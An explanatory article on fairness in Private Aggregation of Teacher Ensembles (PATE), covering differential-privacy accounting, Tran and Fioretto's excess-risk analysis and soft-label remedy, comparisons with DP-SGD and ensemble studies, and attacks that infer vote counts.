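# Ferdinando Fioretto and Cuong Tran on fairness in private teacher ensembles (PATE)

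## How private teacher ensembles work and how their unfairness is measured

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a way to train a machine-learning model on sensitive records, such as patients' medical histories, so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person. The data's owner splits the records into separate slices and trains a model, called a teacher, on each slice. The teachers vote on how to label a set of public records, the owner adds random noise to the vote counts, and another model, called the student, learns from the winning labels. The owner releases only the student.

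The noise gives everyone in the data the same formal protection, but it may not reduce accuracy equally for everyone. Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto have studied this question with several co-authors. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in the preprint *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, reported that PATE can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, and looked for the causes. Tran and Fioretto (2023) reworked that analysis in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). SF-PATE builds group fairness into the ensemble. It was released as a preprint in 2022 and also appeared at IJCAI in 2023, with Tran and Keyu Zhu as joint first authors.

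These papers are part of a wider body of work on how privacy affects fairness. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) surveys how privacy noise can harm both trained models and public decisions, such as the division of school funds by census counts. In a 2024 talk, *The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning*, Fioretto extended the concern to pruned networks, efficient fine-tuning and the choice of hardware. McCance, in *UVA Darden LaCross AI Institute Awards Fellowships in AI Research*, announced a 2025 fellowship that supports a further project on privacy and fairness in AI pipelines.

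### Differential privacy

PATE's guarantee is an instance of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what a procedure puts out. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

The number ε measures privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more privacy. One person's presence can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most about six times as likely when ε = 1.8. The number δ allows a small chance that this bound fails.

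Two properties of the privacy guarantee matter for PATE. Privacy losses accumulate predictably when a procedure answers several queries about the same data, and later use of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee as long as no one goes back to the data.

### From split data to a student

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). The data owner splits the private data into k parts that share no records and trains one teacher on each, using any learning algorithm that suits the task. The teachers have no privacy protection and may well have memorised details of their training data, so the owner keeps them secret.

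The public records come without labels. For each such record x, every teacher predicts a class, and the procedure counts the votes for each class c. It then adds an independent random number to each count and releases only the class with the highest noisy total:

noisy vote(x) = the class c that maximises (votes for c) + N(0, σ²),

where N(0, σ²) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose 90 of 150 teachers choose "will repay" for a loan applicant and 60 choose "will default". If the noise happens to subtract 25 from the first count and add 20 to the second, the totals become 65 and 80, and the student learns the label that lost the real vote.

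The original version of PATE drew its noise from a Laplace distribution. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) switched to Gaussian noise in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. Gaussian noise produces extreme values less often, so the label with the most teacher votes wins more often. They also proposed versions that don't label a record when the teachers disagree too much. Tran and Fioretto analyse the Gaussian version that labels every record, and caution that skipping contested records could bias the student's training sample.

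The student then trains on the m public records and their released labels. In Tran and Fioretto's notation it chooses the parameters θ that minimise

Σ ℓ(student's prediction on x, label of x) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is a loss that penalises wrong predictions and the term with λ, the regularisation term, discourages large parameters. Since the student sees nothing private except the noisy labels, all of the privacy loss occurs during labelling. Users can query the student without limit, or take it apart and read its parameters, and ε does not rise. A survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), does point out that existing variants of PATE assume honest teachers, and that attacks become much more powerful when an adversary corrupts some of them.

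### What the labels cost in privacy

Because the data is split among the teachers, each person's record can affect only one of them. At worst, that teacher's vote moves from one class to another, lowering one count by one and raising another by one. To protect privacy, the noise has to hide a change of that size, however large the dataset.

To add up the cost over many labels, Papernot and colleagues used Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that suits Gaussian noise. It measures the distance between the output distributions P and Q that two neighbouring datasets produce by

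D_γ(P‖Q) = 1/(γ−1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^γ],

where the order γ > 1 sets how heavily the measure weighs outputs that are much likelier under P than under Q. One noisy vote costs at most γ/σ² on this scale. Costs at the same order simply add, so m labels cost mγ/σ², and a standard theorem converts the total back into ordinary differential privacy at the price of one more term:

ε = mγ/σ² + log(1/δ)/(γ−1).

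The order γ is a tool of the proof and has no effect on the algorithm, so one may pick the value that gives the smallest ε. Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = 1 + σ√(log(1/δ)/m), and then

ε = m/σ² + (2/σ)·√(m·log(1/δ)).

Tran and Fioretto label m = 200 public records, and in many of their experiments σ = 50. If δ is set to 0.0001 for illustration, ε is smallest when γ is about 11.7. The two terms are then 0.94 and 0.86, which add up to an ε of about 1.8. Doubling the noise to σ = 100 lowers ε to about 0.88, while doubling the number of labels to 400 instead raises it to about 2.6.

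The formula for ε does not include the number of teachers. Noise of σ = 50 gives the same ε with 20 teachers as with 200, but it changes the result of a vote among 20 far more often. This is why the size of the ensemble matters so much to the fairness analysis.

The formula also gives a worst-case figure, because it counts the same privacy loss for every label. When nearly all the teachers agree, one changed vote is very unlikely to alter the outcome, so a finer analysis can count much less loss for that label. In the 2016 experiments, simple accounting gave an ε of about 26 for 1,000 labels on a set of house-number photographs (SVHN) and 5.80 for 100 labels on handwritten digits (MNIST). Papernot and colleagues reduced these to 8.19 and 2.04 by considering how strongly the teachers agreed. But the finer figure depends on the private votes, so anyone publishing it has to add noise to it as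 well.

### Excess risk and the excess-risk gap

Whether privacy and fairness conflict depends partly on the kind of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment. As Fioretto and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork and co-authors showed in 2012 that differential privacy is a special case of this idea, since it requires similar datasets to produce similar outputs. Group fairness, which can conflict with privacy, requires some statistic, such as the error rate, to be equal across groups that share a protected characteristic like sex, race or age. Rachel Cummings and co-authors proved in 2019 that a differentially private classifier with δ = 0 cannot give all groups exactly equal true-positive rates and still be more accurate than a constant guess.

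Tran and Fioretto's measure concerns groups, but it compares how much each group loses to the noise, and leaves aside how accurate the student is for each group in absolute terms. They imagine two students that learn from the same teachers and the same public records. One trains on noise-free votes and ends with parameters θ*. The other trains on noisy votes and ends with parameters θ̃. The excess risk of group a is the difference between their losses on that group's records:

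R(a) = E[L(θ̃; a)] − L(θ*; a).

The expectation E averages over the random noise, and Tran and Fioretto estimate it from 100 repetitions. Their theorems allow any smooth loss, while their experiments count mistakes, so that excess risk there is simply accuracy lost. The excess-risk gap is the largest difference between any two groups:

ξ = max over groups a, a′ of R(a) − R(a′).

In their example, a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B without privacy, and for 70% of each group with privacy. The private model is perfectly fair by the usual test of equal accuracy. It is unfair by this measure, because privacy lowers accuracy by 20 points for group A and 10 points for group B, a gap of 10 points.

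Conversely, the gap can be zero even when the student serves one group far worse than the other, as when two groups start at 90% and 60% accuracy and both lose ten points. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the noise, but someone deciding whether to use the student on loan applicants would also need each group's accuracy.

A more serious limit is that the baseline, the noise-free student, learns from the same ensemble, whose teachers have each trained on a small slice of the data. Splitting the data is part of what makes PATE private, but it also makes each teacher less accurate. With 250 teachers on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that a single teacher averaged 83.86% accuracy, against 99.18% for one model trained on all the data. Voting recovers much of the lost accuracy, and the ensemble's labels were 93.18% accurate even with noise. But it may not recover accuracy for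 every group. If a group is so rare that most slices hold only a handful of its members, the teachers may make the same errors on it, and the noise-free vote will then be wrong too. Both students learn these errors, which cancel out when one student's risk is subtracted from the other's, so the group's excess risk can be close to zero.

The written definition adds to the difficulty because its loss compares the student's predictions with the ensemble's noise-free vote, while the 90% and 80% in the example are accuracies measured against the true labels. The two measures agree when the ensemble is right, but differ for the groups harmed by splitting the data among teachers.

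### Early comparisons with noisy gradient training

Other teams had begun to measure PATE's effects on rare classes at about the same time, mostly by comparing it with DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately. DP-SGD uses no teachers. At each training step, it takes a small random batch of private examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction to move the parameters to reduce the error on that example. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the results, and adds Gaussian noise before updating the model. Eugene Bagdasaryan and co-authors had found in 2019 that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others.

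Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, compared how accurately the two methods classify a rare digit. They used 500 MNIST training images of the digit "8" and 5,000 of every other digit. They trained models with each method five times at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15, using 50 teachers for PATE. Both methods did worse on the rare digit, but PATE was about twice as accurate on it as DP-SGD at the same ε, and PATE's accuracy changed little as ε varied. They suggest that DP-SGD adds noise at every update, which overwhelms the weak signal from rare examples, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise.

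Their second dataset, SVHN, gives the conclusion much weaker support. They halved the number of "8"s to 2,500, compared with 5,000 for most other digits, and both methods then scored below 5% on that digit at ε = 5 and ε = 8. PATE's results varied less from run to run, but that consistency doesn't make it fairer when it almost never recognises an "8". The finding that PATE is less unequal therefore depends on the MNIST results. The "groups" are also the digit classes that the model is trained to predict, not people who share a protected characteristic.

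The same paper illustrates the downside of splitting the data. PATE treated the digits most evenly with ten teachers. With 250 teachers on MNIST, accuracy on the rare digit fell to nearly zero, which is unsurprising because splitting 500 images among 250 teachers gives each only two, compared with 20 of every other digit. On SVHN the same collapse came at 100 teachers. Uniyal and colleagues attribute it to the shortage of training examples. Adding teachers makes the vote more robust to noise, which should shrink the excess-risk gap, but it can also leave teachers with too few examples of a small group to learn to recognise it.

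*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Ganev, 2021), a separate paper with almost the same title, made the comparison for models that generate images. These models pair a generator, which produces synthetic images, with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. PATE-GAN replaces the discriminator with an ensemble of teachers and a student trained on their noisy votes, while DP-WGAN trains the discriminator with DP-SGD. Ganev cut the "8"s in MNIST to 25% or 10% of their original number, had each model generate a synthetic dataset, trained simple classifiers on that dataset, and measured how many real digits of each class they recognised. The table gives the average shortfall against classifiers trained on real images, with each class weighted by its size in the real data, so lower values are better.

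| Model | "8"s kept | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-WGAN | 25% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| PATE-GAN | 25% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| DP-WGAN | 10% | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| PATE-GAN | 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

PATE-GAN does far better on this average, and its two rows are identical to two decimal places. Yet in the 10% setting it generated no "8"s. This loss barely affects the average because "8"s made up only about one in ninety of the real images. Ganev tried up to 100 teachers, and adding more did not help. The noise did not cause the loss either, since the digit was still missing when Ganev switched the privacy protection off. A measure such as the excess-risk gap, whose baseline is the noise-free version of the same ensemble, would therefore show no harm to the "8"s here.

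## Why the noise costs some groups more accuracy

Tran and Fioretto explain the unequal loss of accuracy in three steps. The noise flips some labels, the flipped labels change the student's parameters, and this change lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. Four factors affect the outcome. The data owner chooses two of them, the number of teachers k and the strength of regularisation λ. The other two are the size of a public record's input values and the record's distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

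### How often the noise flips a label

A record's flipping probability is the chance that the noise changes which label wins the vote. With two classes, it depends on the noise and on the vote margin M, the number of votes by which the winner leads. Each count gets its own noise with standard deviation σ, so the difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation √2·σ. The label flips when that difference overturns the margin:

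flipping probability = 1 − Φ(M / (√2·σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Tran and Fioretto's Theorem 3 is the case in which all k teachers agree, so that M = k. At σ = 50, a unanimous vote flips 39% of the time with 20 teachers and 1.7% of the time with 150. With more than two classes the winner has to beat every rival, so flips are more common than the formula gives, but all of Tran and Fioretto's experiments use two.

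The general formula can explain why groups differ, but Theorem 3 can't by itself, because it assumes that every vote is unanimous. Suppose that 150 teachers typically split 135 to 15 on one group's records and 90 to 60 on another's. With the same noise, about 4.5% of the first group's labels flip, compared with about 34% of the second's. Records near the decision boundary tend to get close votes, so a group with many such records has more of its labels flipped.

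Adding teachers makes flips rarer for both groups, but it doesn't steadily narrow the gap between them. In the table, only the size of the ensemble changes, while the vote shares and the noise stay fixed.

| Teachers | Flips in a 90%–10% vote | Flips in a 60%–40% vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 48% | 7 points |
| 150 | 4.5% | 34% | 29 points |
| 300 | 0.03% | 20% | 20 points |
| 600 | almost 0% | 4.5% | 4.5 points |

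Both groups' labels are close to random with 20 teachers and mostly correct with 600. For these vote shares, the difference between the groups peaks at about 150 teachers, which is also the number used in many of Tran and Fioretto's experiments.

### How flipped labels move the student

The model deviation Δ is the distance between the student's parameters after training on noisy votes and after training on noise-free votes. Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on its average. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and that the label enters the loss only through a term c·y·h(x), where c is a constant, y is the label and h(x) is the student's score for the record. Logistic and squared losses have this form.

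Under these assumptions, flipping one label changes the slope of the training objective by an amount proportional to the gradient of h at that record. The regularisation term makes the bowl steeper, so a change of slope of size s can shift its lowest point by at most s/λ. Adding up the flips over the m public records, and averaging over the noise, gives

E[Δ] ≤ |c|/(mλ) · Σ p_x · g_x,

where p_x is the flipping probability of record x and g_x is the largest gradient that h can have there. (The 1/m appears because the proof averages the loss over the records, while the training objective given earlier sums it.)

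In logistic regression |c| = 1 and g_x is ‖x‖, the length, or norm, of the record's input vector. The student's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a record with larger inputs has more effect on the weights. Tran and Fioretto rescale every feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one, which makes the norm a rough measure of how unusual a record is. A record with a norm of 15 whose label flips 4.5% of the time adds about as much to the bound as a record with a norm of 2 whose label flips 34% of the time.

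### Why the same move costs groups different amounts

Both groups get the same student, so the final step concerns how sensitive each group's loss is to a change in the parameters. Theorem 1 bounds the excess-risk gap ξ:

ξ ≤ 2 · max‖G_a‖ · E[Δ] + ½ · max β_a · E[Δ²].

Here G_a is the gradient, or slope, of group a's average loss at the noise-free student's parameters. The smoothness β_a limits how quickly that gradient can change. Both maxima are over all groups.

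Input norms also matter. In logistic regression, the gradient for one record is (predicted probability − label)·x, so its length is the prediction error times the input's norm. A group's smoothness, β_a, is a quarter of its largest squared norm, so doubling the largest norm quadruples β_a. Tran and Fioretto conclude that unequal group sizes are not the only cause of unfairness, because two groups of the same size can lose different amounts of accuracy if one has more unusual records or closer votes. The vote example above is enough to show this. Group size can still contribute indirectly, since teachers that see few members of a group may disagree more about it.

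Theorem 1 has a weakness as an explanation of the gap, though. Its proof derives an expression containing the difference between two groups' gradients, G_a − G_a′, then replaces that difference with twice the largest gradient. If two groups are identical, the difference and the true gap are both zero, but the final bound stays positive. A factor that raises the bound therefore doesn't necessarily raise unfairness.

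How much this matters depends on the regularisation weight λ. At the noise-free optimum, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, must balance the gradient of the regularisation term. If λ is tiny, the weighted gradients almost cancel each other. With two groups, the gradients then point in opposite directions, the smaller group has the larger one, and its size indicates fairly well how much the two differ. If λ is large, both groups can have a large gradient component in the same direction. The bound includes this shared component even though it affects both groups equally.

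There is also an error in the proof of Corollary 2, which supplies the bound on E[Δ²] that Theorem 1 needs:

E[Δ²] ≤ c²/(mλ²) · Σ p_x² · g_x².

The proof squares the bound on the average deviation, but the average of a square can be much larger than the square of an average. If a flip happens 4.5% of the time and moves the parameters by one unit, the average deviation is 0.045 and its square is about 0.002, while the average squared deviation is 0.045. Squaring the deviation for each draw of the noise before averaging corrects the error. Each label either flips (1) or doesn't (0), and squaring leaves both values unchanged, so the corrected bound has the flipping probability p_x where the paper has p_x². For a record whose label flips 4.5% of the time, the corrected bound is about 22 times larger. It still rises with the flipping probability and the gradient and falls with λ, so the qualitative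 argument holds.

### What the experiments found

Tran and Fioretto tested the four factors on four tabular datasets and one set of face photographs.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Income | High or low income | White and non-white |
| Bank | Whether a customer takes out a term deposit | Under and over 60 |
| Parkinsons | Whether a symptom score exceeds the median | Women and men |
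| Credit card | Whether a customer defaults | Women and men |
| UTKFace | Gender of the person in a photograph | Nine age bands |

Fioretto and Tran used a random 75% of each dataset as the teachers' private data. They drew the student's 200 records from the rest and tested the student on what remained.

On the credit card data, with σ = 50 and 150 teachers, increasing λ reduced the model deviation and narrowed the gap in excess risk between women and men, but large values also made the student less accurate. With λ fixed at 100, adding teachers also reduced both the deviation and the gap, and at first improved accuracy. Very large ensembles were less accurate, with or without noise, which Tran and Fioretto attribute to each teacher having less data. Tran and colleagues had left this trade-off to future work in their 2021 preprint.

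The gap in lost accuracy narrowed as the ensemble grew, without the peak at mid-sized ensembles that appears in the table of flips. One likely reason is that the student learns from all 200 labels together. It can often recover the right answer when a third of the labels are wrong, but it has little to learn from when nearly half are. In that case, the group it would have predicted most accurately has the most accuracy to lose.

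A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. If λ is large enough, regularisation keeps both students' parameters near zero, so the two students behave alike but neither has learned much. Very large ensembles can also narrow the gap when their teachers have too little data and all make the same mistakes.

Tran and Fioretto examined the two data properties in individual records. In all five datasets, records with larger norms tended to have higher excess risk. They measured closeness to the boundary as 1 − Σ f_c(x)², where f_c(x) is the probability that a classifier trained on the true labels gives to class c. This is 0.5 for a 50%–50% prediction and 0.18 for a 90%–10% one. Records closer to the boundary flipped more often, and records that flipped more often had higher excess risk.

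These correlations agree with the theory, but Tran and Fioretto did not vary the norm while holding the distance to the boundary fixed, or compare groups matched on either property. The results therefore don't show how much of a gap such as the one between women and men comes from unusual records and how much from close votes.

The theorems also don't cover the experiments with neural networks, because the proofs need a convex loss. Tran and Fioretto used logistic regression, whose loss is convex, to compare the actual deviation with its bound over 1,000 runs. Their other experiments used networks with two hidden layers for tabular data and convolutional networks for photographs. The effects went in the predicted direction, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the account also holds for networks. Distance between parameters is harder to interpret for networks, because two networks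 with the same hidden units in a different order can make identical predictions even though their parameters are far apart.

### A bound based on confidence margins

Theorem 1 concerns loss, and a record's loss can rise without changing its predicted label. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, worked with accuracy directly. Their central quantity is the confidence margin ρ(x), the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If L_x limits how fast this margin can change as the parameters move, a prediction can change only when the parameters move by at least |ρ(x)|/L_x. It follows that, for any group and any two models h and h′,

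|accuracy of h − accuracy of h′| ≤ E[L_x/|ρ(x)|] · ‖h − h′‖,

where the expectation is over the records in the group.

This supports the claim that closeness to the boundary matters, since a small margin makes the ratio large, but it complicates the claim about input norms. In a linear classifier with no constant term, L_x is 2‖x‖ and the margin also scales with x, so doubling every value in a record leaves the ratio unchanged. A prediction's fragility therefore depends on how close the record is to the boundary relative to its size, not on the norm alone. The norm may still matter at the earlier step, where records with large inputs move the student's parameters further from their noise-free values.

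Mangold and colleagues applied their result to DP-SGD and to output perturbation, which trains a model normally and then adds noise to the finished parameters. They showed that the change in fairness due to privacy shrinks at a rate of roughly √p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. The guarantee is useful only with a lot of data. For logistic regression with output perturbation at ε = 1, privacy could shift their measure of accuracy parity by at most 0.0975 (nearly ten percentage points) with about 182,000 records of celebrity photographs, and by at most 0.0026 with about 1.5 million census records. Both bounds are relative to the non-private model, which may itself be unfair.

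They did not study PATE, but their inequality holds for any two models, so one could combine it with Theorem 2's bound on the deviation. More private data would then help by making the noise less likely to change the result of the vote. An owner with four times as many records could train 600 teachers instead of 150 without giving any teacher less data. At the same σ, and so the same ε, the noise would flip a 60%–40% vote 4.5% of the time instead of 34%.

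### Whether voting itself helps groups equally

Even without noise, combining models may help some groups more than others. Excess risk does not measure this effect, and results from research on ordinary ensembles conflict.

In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles helped most where single models did worst. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, combining 20 networks raised accuracy by a relative 14% to 29% on the ten hardest classes and 1% to 4% on the ten easiest. When the task was to predict hair colour from celebrity photographs, accuracy on the under-represented male group rose from 9.44% to 21.80%.

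Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, often found the opposite when they defined groups by age, gender or race. An ensemble of ten networks was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a single network at predicting whether a person in the FairFace photographs was at least 40, but it widened the difference in true-positive rates between men and women by 1.7 points. On UTKFace, which Tran and Fioretto also used, ensembling widened the difference between men and women by 1.5 points when predicting age, but narrowed the difference between younger and older people by 0.6 points when predicting gender. Predicting gender is closer to Tran and Fioretto's task, so it is not obvious that the ensemble itself was already widening the difference between groups on their photographs.

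Both teams point to disagreement among the models, since combining models that always agree changes nothing. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing. Each input for one group combined two different images, while each input for the other group contained the same image twice. The networks disagreed more about the first group, and only that group gained noticeably from the ensemble.

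In PATE, disagreement among the teachers also produces close votes, which noise can flip. The groups that teachers disagree about most may therefore gain the most accuracy from voting but also lose the most to the noise. We can't tell from either study which effect is larger, because neither added privacy noise and each trained all its models on the same data.

Earlier work, including *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025), showed that ensembles sometimes help disadvantaged groups, but gave no conditions that guarantee it. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) proved one such condition for two-class problems in *OxEnsemble*. Majority voting does not lower a group's recall, the share of its positive cases that the model finds, if the models are more often confidently right than confidently wrong about those cases. If the models' errors are independent, each model only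 needs a recall above 50% on the group. When the condition holds for every group, no group loses recall, but unequal gains can still widen the gap between groups.

When independent voters are each right less than 50% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In PATE, enlarging the ensemble can push the teachers' accuracy on a small group below 50%, because each teacher then trains on fewer members of that group.

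## Training the student on vote shares

Tran and Fioretto's remedy changes what the student learns from a vote. In ordinary PATE it gets a hard label, which is just the class that won the noisy vote, so a near-tie and a landslide produce the same kind of label. Tran and Fioretto propose soft labels instead, which give each class's share of the votes. With k teachers, the noisy share of class c on record x is

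share_c(x) = (votes for c + N(0, σ²)) / k.

The student then trains on every class at once, with the usual loss for each class weighted by its share:

ℓ′ = Σ_c share_c(x) · ℓ(student's prediction on x, c).

A 60%–40% vote therefore pulls the student mostly towards the winning class but partly towards the other one.

The training uses no group attribute, which matters where an owner can't collect data on race or sex, or where privacy law such as the EU's GDPR restricts its use. It also avoids the extra privacy loss that would come from choosing the number of teachers or the regularisation weight λ to improve fairness. Tran and Fioretto point out that this loss arises because the choice would depend on the private data. The owner would still need group labels for some test data to check that the gap had narrowed.

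### Close votes and unanimous votes

If 150 teachers split 76 to 74 and σ = 50, noise flips the hard label about 49% of the time. The winner's noisy share averages about one half, but its standard deviation is σ/k = 0.33. The table extends the comparison to less even votes. A hard label counts as 1 if it names the true winner and 0 otherwise, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Vote | Hard label for the winner | Soft label for the winner |
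|---|---|---|
| 76–74 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.51 (0.33) |
| 90–60 | 0.66 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.33) |
| 135–15 | 0.96 (0.21) | 0.90 (0.33) |
| 150–0 | 0.98 (0.13) | 1.00 (0.33) |

On the closest vote, soft and hard labels have almost the same average, but soft labels vary less. On a unanimous vote, hard labels vary less because picking the winner removes nearly all the noise, which soft labels keep. The two vary about equally when the vote is 115 to 35. Soft labels should therefore help most in groups with many close votes, and may do some harm in groups with lopsided votes. That harm could account for part of any narrowing of the gap between groups.

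Noisy shares can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. The winning class's share does so about 13% of the time in the 76–74 vote and half the time in a unanimous one. A negative share gives the class a negative weight, so the student can lower its loss by fitting that class worse. Tran and Fioretto note that the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss when all teachers agree, but this is true only before noise is added.

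Negative weights can also break an assumption of Theorem 2, which bounds how far noise moves the student's parameters. The theorem assumes a convex loss for every record. In logistic regression with two classes, a record's weighted loss is convex only if its two noisy shares add up to at least zero. At σ = 50, the sum is negative 1.7% of the time with 150 teachers and 39% of the time with 20, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover soft labels. The published method doesn't limit shares to between 0 and 1. The owner could do so without weakening privacy, but this would lower the winner's average share in a unanimous vote from 1 to about 0.87.

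### What the tests found

Tran and Fioretto compared hard and soft labels at different values of ε, which they set by changing σ. They used all five of their datasets with 20 teachers, and all but the face photographs with 150. On the credit card data, soft labels reduced the model deviation. On both the credit card data and the photographs, soft labels brought the groups' excess risks closer together, with accuracy that was as good or better. Tran and colleagues had reported the same pattern for the bank and Parkinsons data in their 2021 preprint. Both papers describe the other tests as consistent with these results, but they plot the improvement without stating its size.

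The results with 20 teachers are plausible even though each share has a standard deviation of 2.5 at σ = 50, because hard labels are also very unreliable in that setting. If all 20 teachers agree, the difference between the two noisy shares has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.28. The ratio for a hard label scored as +1 or −1 is 0.23. With 150 unanimous teachers, the hard label has the higher ratio, 3.7 against 2.1 for the soft label. Soft labels can therefore help when the noise overwhelms nearly every vote, as well as when the teachers are split.

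Neither paper says which noise-free student is the baseline for the soft-label student. The definition of excess risk uses a student trained on the ordinary noise-free vote. If that student is the baseline for both methods, a lower excess risk for a group means that soft labels made the private student more accurate for that group. But if the baseline for soft labels is a student trained on noise-free shares, the excess risk could fall just because that baseline was less accurate. The good overall accuracy makes a large effect of this kind less likely, but it doesn't rule one out for a small group.

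The choice also affects the model deviation. On a 76–74 vote, the noise-free hard label is 1 and the noisy soft label averages 0.51, so they differ by 0.49 even when the noise averages out. The noise-free share is also 0.51, so the average difference from it is zero. Some of the reported fall in deviation could therefore come from a change of baseline.

Tran and Fioretto also link their remedy to robustness. Papernot and other co-authors had found in 2016 that training on soft labels can make a classifier harder to fool with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Tran and Fioretto see a parallel between a robust model, whose predictions change little when its input changes, and a strongly agreeing ensemble, whose vote changes little when noise is added. They leave open whether more robust private models would also be fairer. Soft labels don't make the ensemble more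 robust in this sense, since the teachers disagree as much as before.

### Whether soft labels cost more privacy

The paper claims that soft labels reveal no more private information than hard ones. This is correct under the worst-case accounting it uses. The proof by Papernot and colleagues shows that the usual privacy loss of γ/σ² per labelled record already covers releasing all the noisy counts. Choosing the winner only processes these already private counts further, so keeping the other counts secret does not lower the worst-case bound.

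The claim does not hold under the tighter, data-dependent accounting, which charges less when the teachers agree. Theorem 6 of Papernot and colleagues requires one outcome to be very likely, and they take that outcome to be the winning label. They bound the chance of any other label by

q = ½ Σ erfc((votes for the winner − votes for c) / 2σ),

where the sum is over the losing classes c and erfc is the complementary error function. With two classes, q is exactly the flipping probability. As q approaches zero, so does the privacy cost.

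Noisy vote shares are continuous, so no single outcome is likely and the theorem doesn't lower the bound on privacy loss. A better proof wouldn't lower it either, because the privacy loss for noisy counts is exactly γ/σ² whenever one teacher's vote changes, however strongly the other teachers agree.

Soft labels would give up the reduction in privacy loss that Theorem 6 gives unanimous hard labels, and the size of that reduction depends on the number of teachers. With 150 teachers, σ = 50 and γ = 11.7 (the order used in the earlier example), the privacy loss from a unanimous hard label falls by only about a quarter, because noise still flips the label 1.7% of the time. With 300 teachers, noise flips it about once in 90,000 votes, and the privacy loss falls by more than 99%.

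Papernot and colleagues relied on such savings in their largest experiment, which used 5,000 teachers to classify printed characters into 150 classes. Standard accounting would have given ε of 8.42 and 10.14 for two of their students. Their results table lists 2.03 and 0.84 instead, although they write that both values are below 1. The first PATE paper had also considered releasing more of the vote counts but, according to *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the benefit to the student didn't justify the loss of privacy.

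### What vote counts reveal about the person being labelled

PATE's guarantee protects the people whose records trained the teachers, but not the person whose record the teachers are labelling. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that the vote counts can reveal sensitive facts about that person. The researchers trained 250 teachers to predict income from census data, after removing the columns on education. They then guessed that a person had a PhD if no more than 75% of the teachers agreed on that person's income. In a test set where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those they flagged had one.

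In the full data, only about 1% of people held PhDs, and the same rule would be right for roughly 3% of the people it flagged. The rule is still a concern for a method meant to help small groups. Wang and colleagues expect teachers to disagree more about under-represented people, because each teacher has seen few of them and overfits to those few. Close votes can therefore identify the people soft labels are supposed to help.

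Hard labels do not fully hide the counts either. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the votes of 250 teachers by submitting the same record many times and observing how often each label came back. They stayed within typical privacy budgets and, on average, miscounted about 11% of the votes for handwritten digits and 5% for house numbers. More noise often made the attack more accurate, since without noise every query returns the same label.

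A soft label reveals much of this information in one query. With 250 teachers and the σ = 40 used in the attack, the noise in each vote share has a standard deviation of only 0.16. An owner who keeps the labels secret and releases only the student avoids exposing them directly, although a student trained on vote shares may still be less confident in its predictions for the same people.

### Other ways to handle disagreement

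*Hot PATE* preserves variety in the teachers' answers without publishing vote shares. It is meant for text generation, where several next words may be equally good and independent teachers would split their votes among them. Cohen and colleagues draw one random number u for each word from an exponential distribution and give the same numbers to every teacher. Each teacher votes for the word with the highest p/u, where p is the probability it assigns to that word. Each teacher still picks a word with probability p, but teachers with identical probabilities always pick the same one, so the votes concentrate on a single word that varies from draw to draw. Since the procedure can release just the noisy winner, it can use the tighter privacy accounting.

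In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues used 10,000 prompts to a language model as teachers. Each prompt listed the same 100 numbers and one private number, and asked for an example from the list. They counted only answers whose votes passed a threshold, where a higher threshold represents stronger privacy. Coordinated voting preserved 20% of the votes at a threshold of 2,000, while independent voting preserved that share only at thresholds of 250 or less.

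They measured the variety of answers, not differences between groups of people. The method also would not help with every close vote. If 150 teachers each give a class a 51% chance, coordination makes them unanimous, and they choose that class 51% of the time. But if 76 teachers are certain of one class and 74 are certain of the other, the vote is still 76 to 74. Coordination would therefore do little for a small group if the teachers disagree because each learned something different from a handful of examples.

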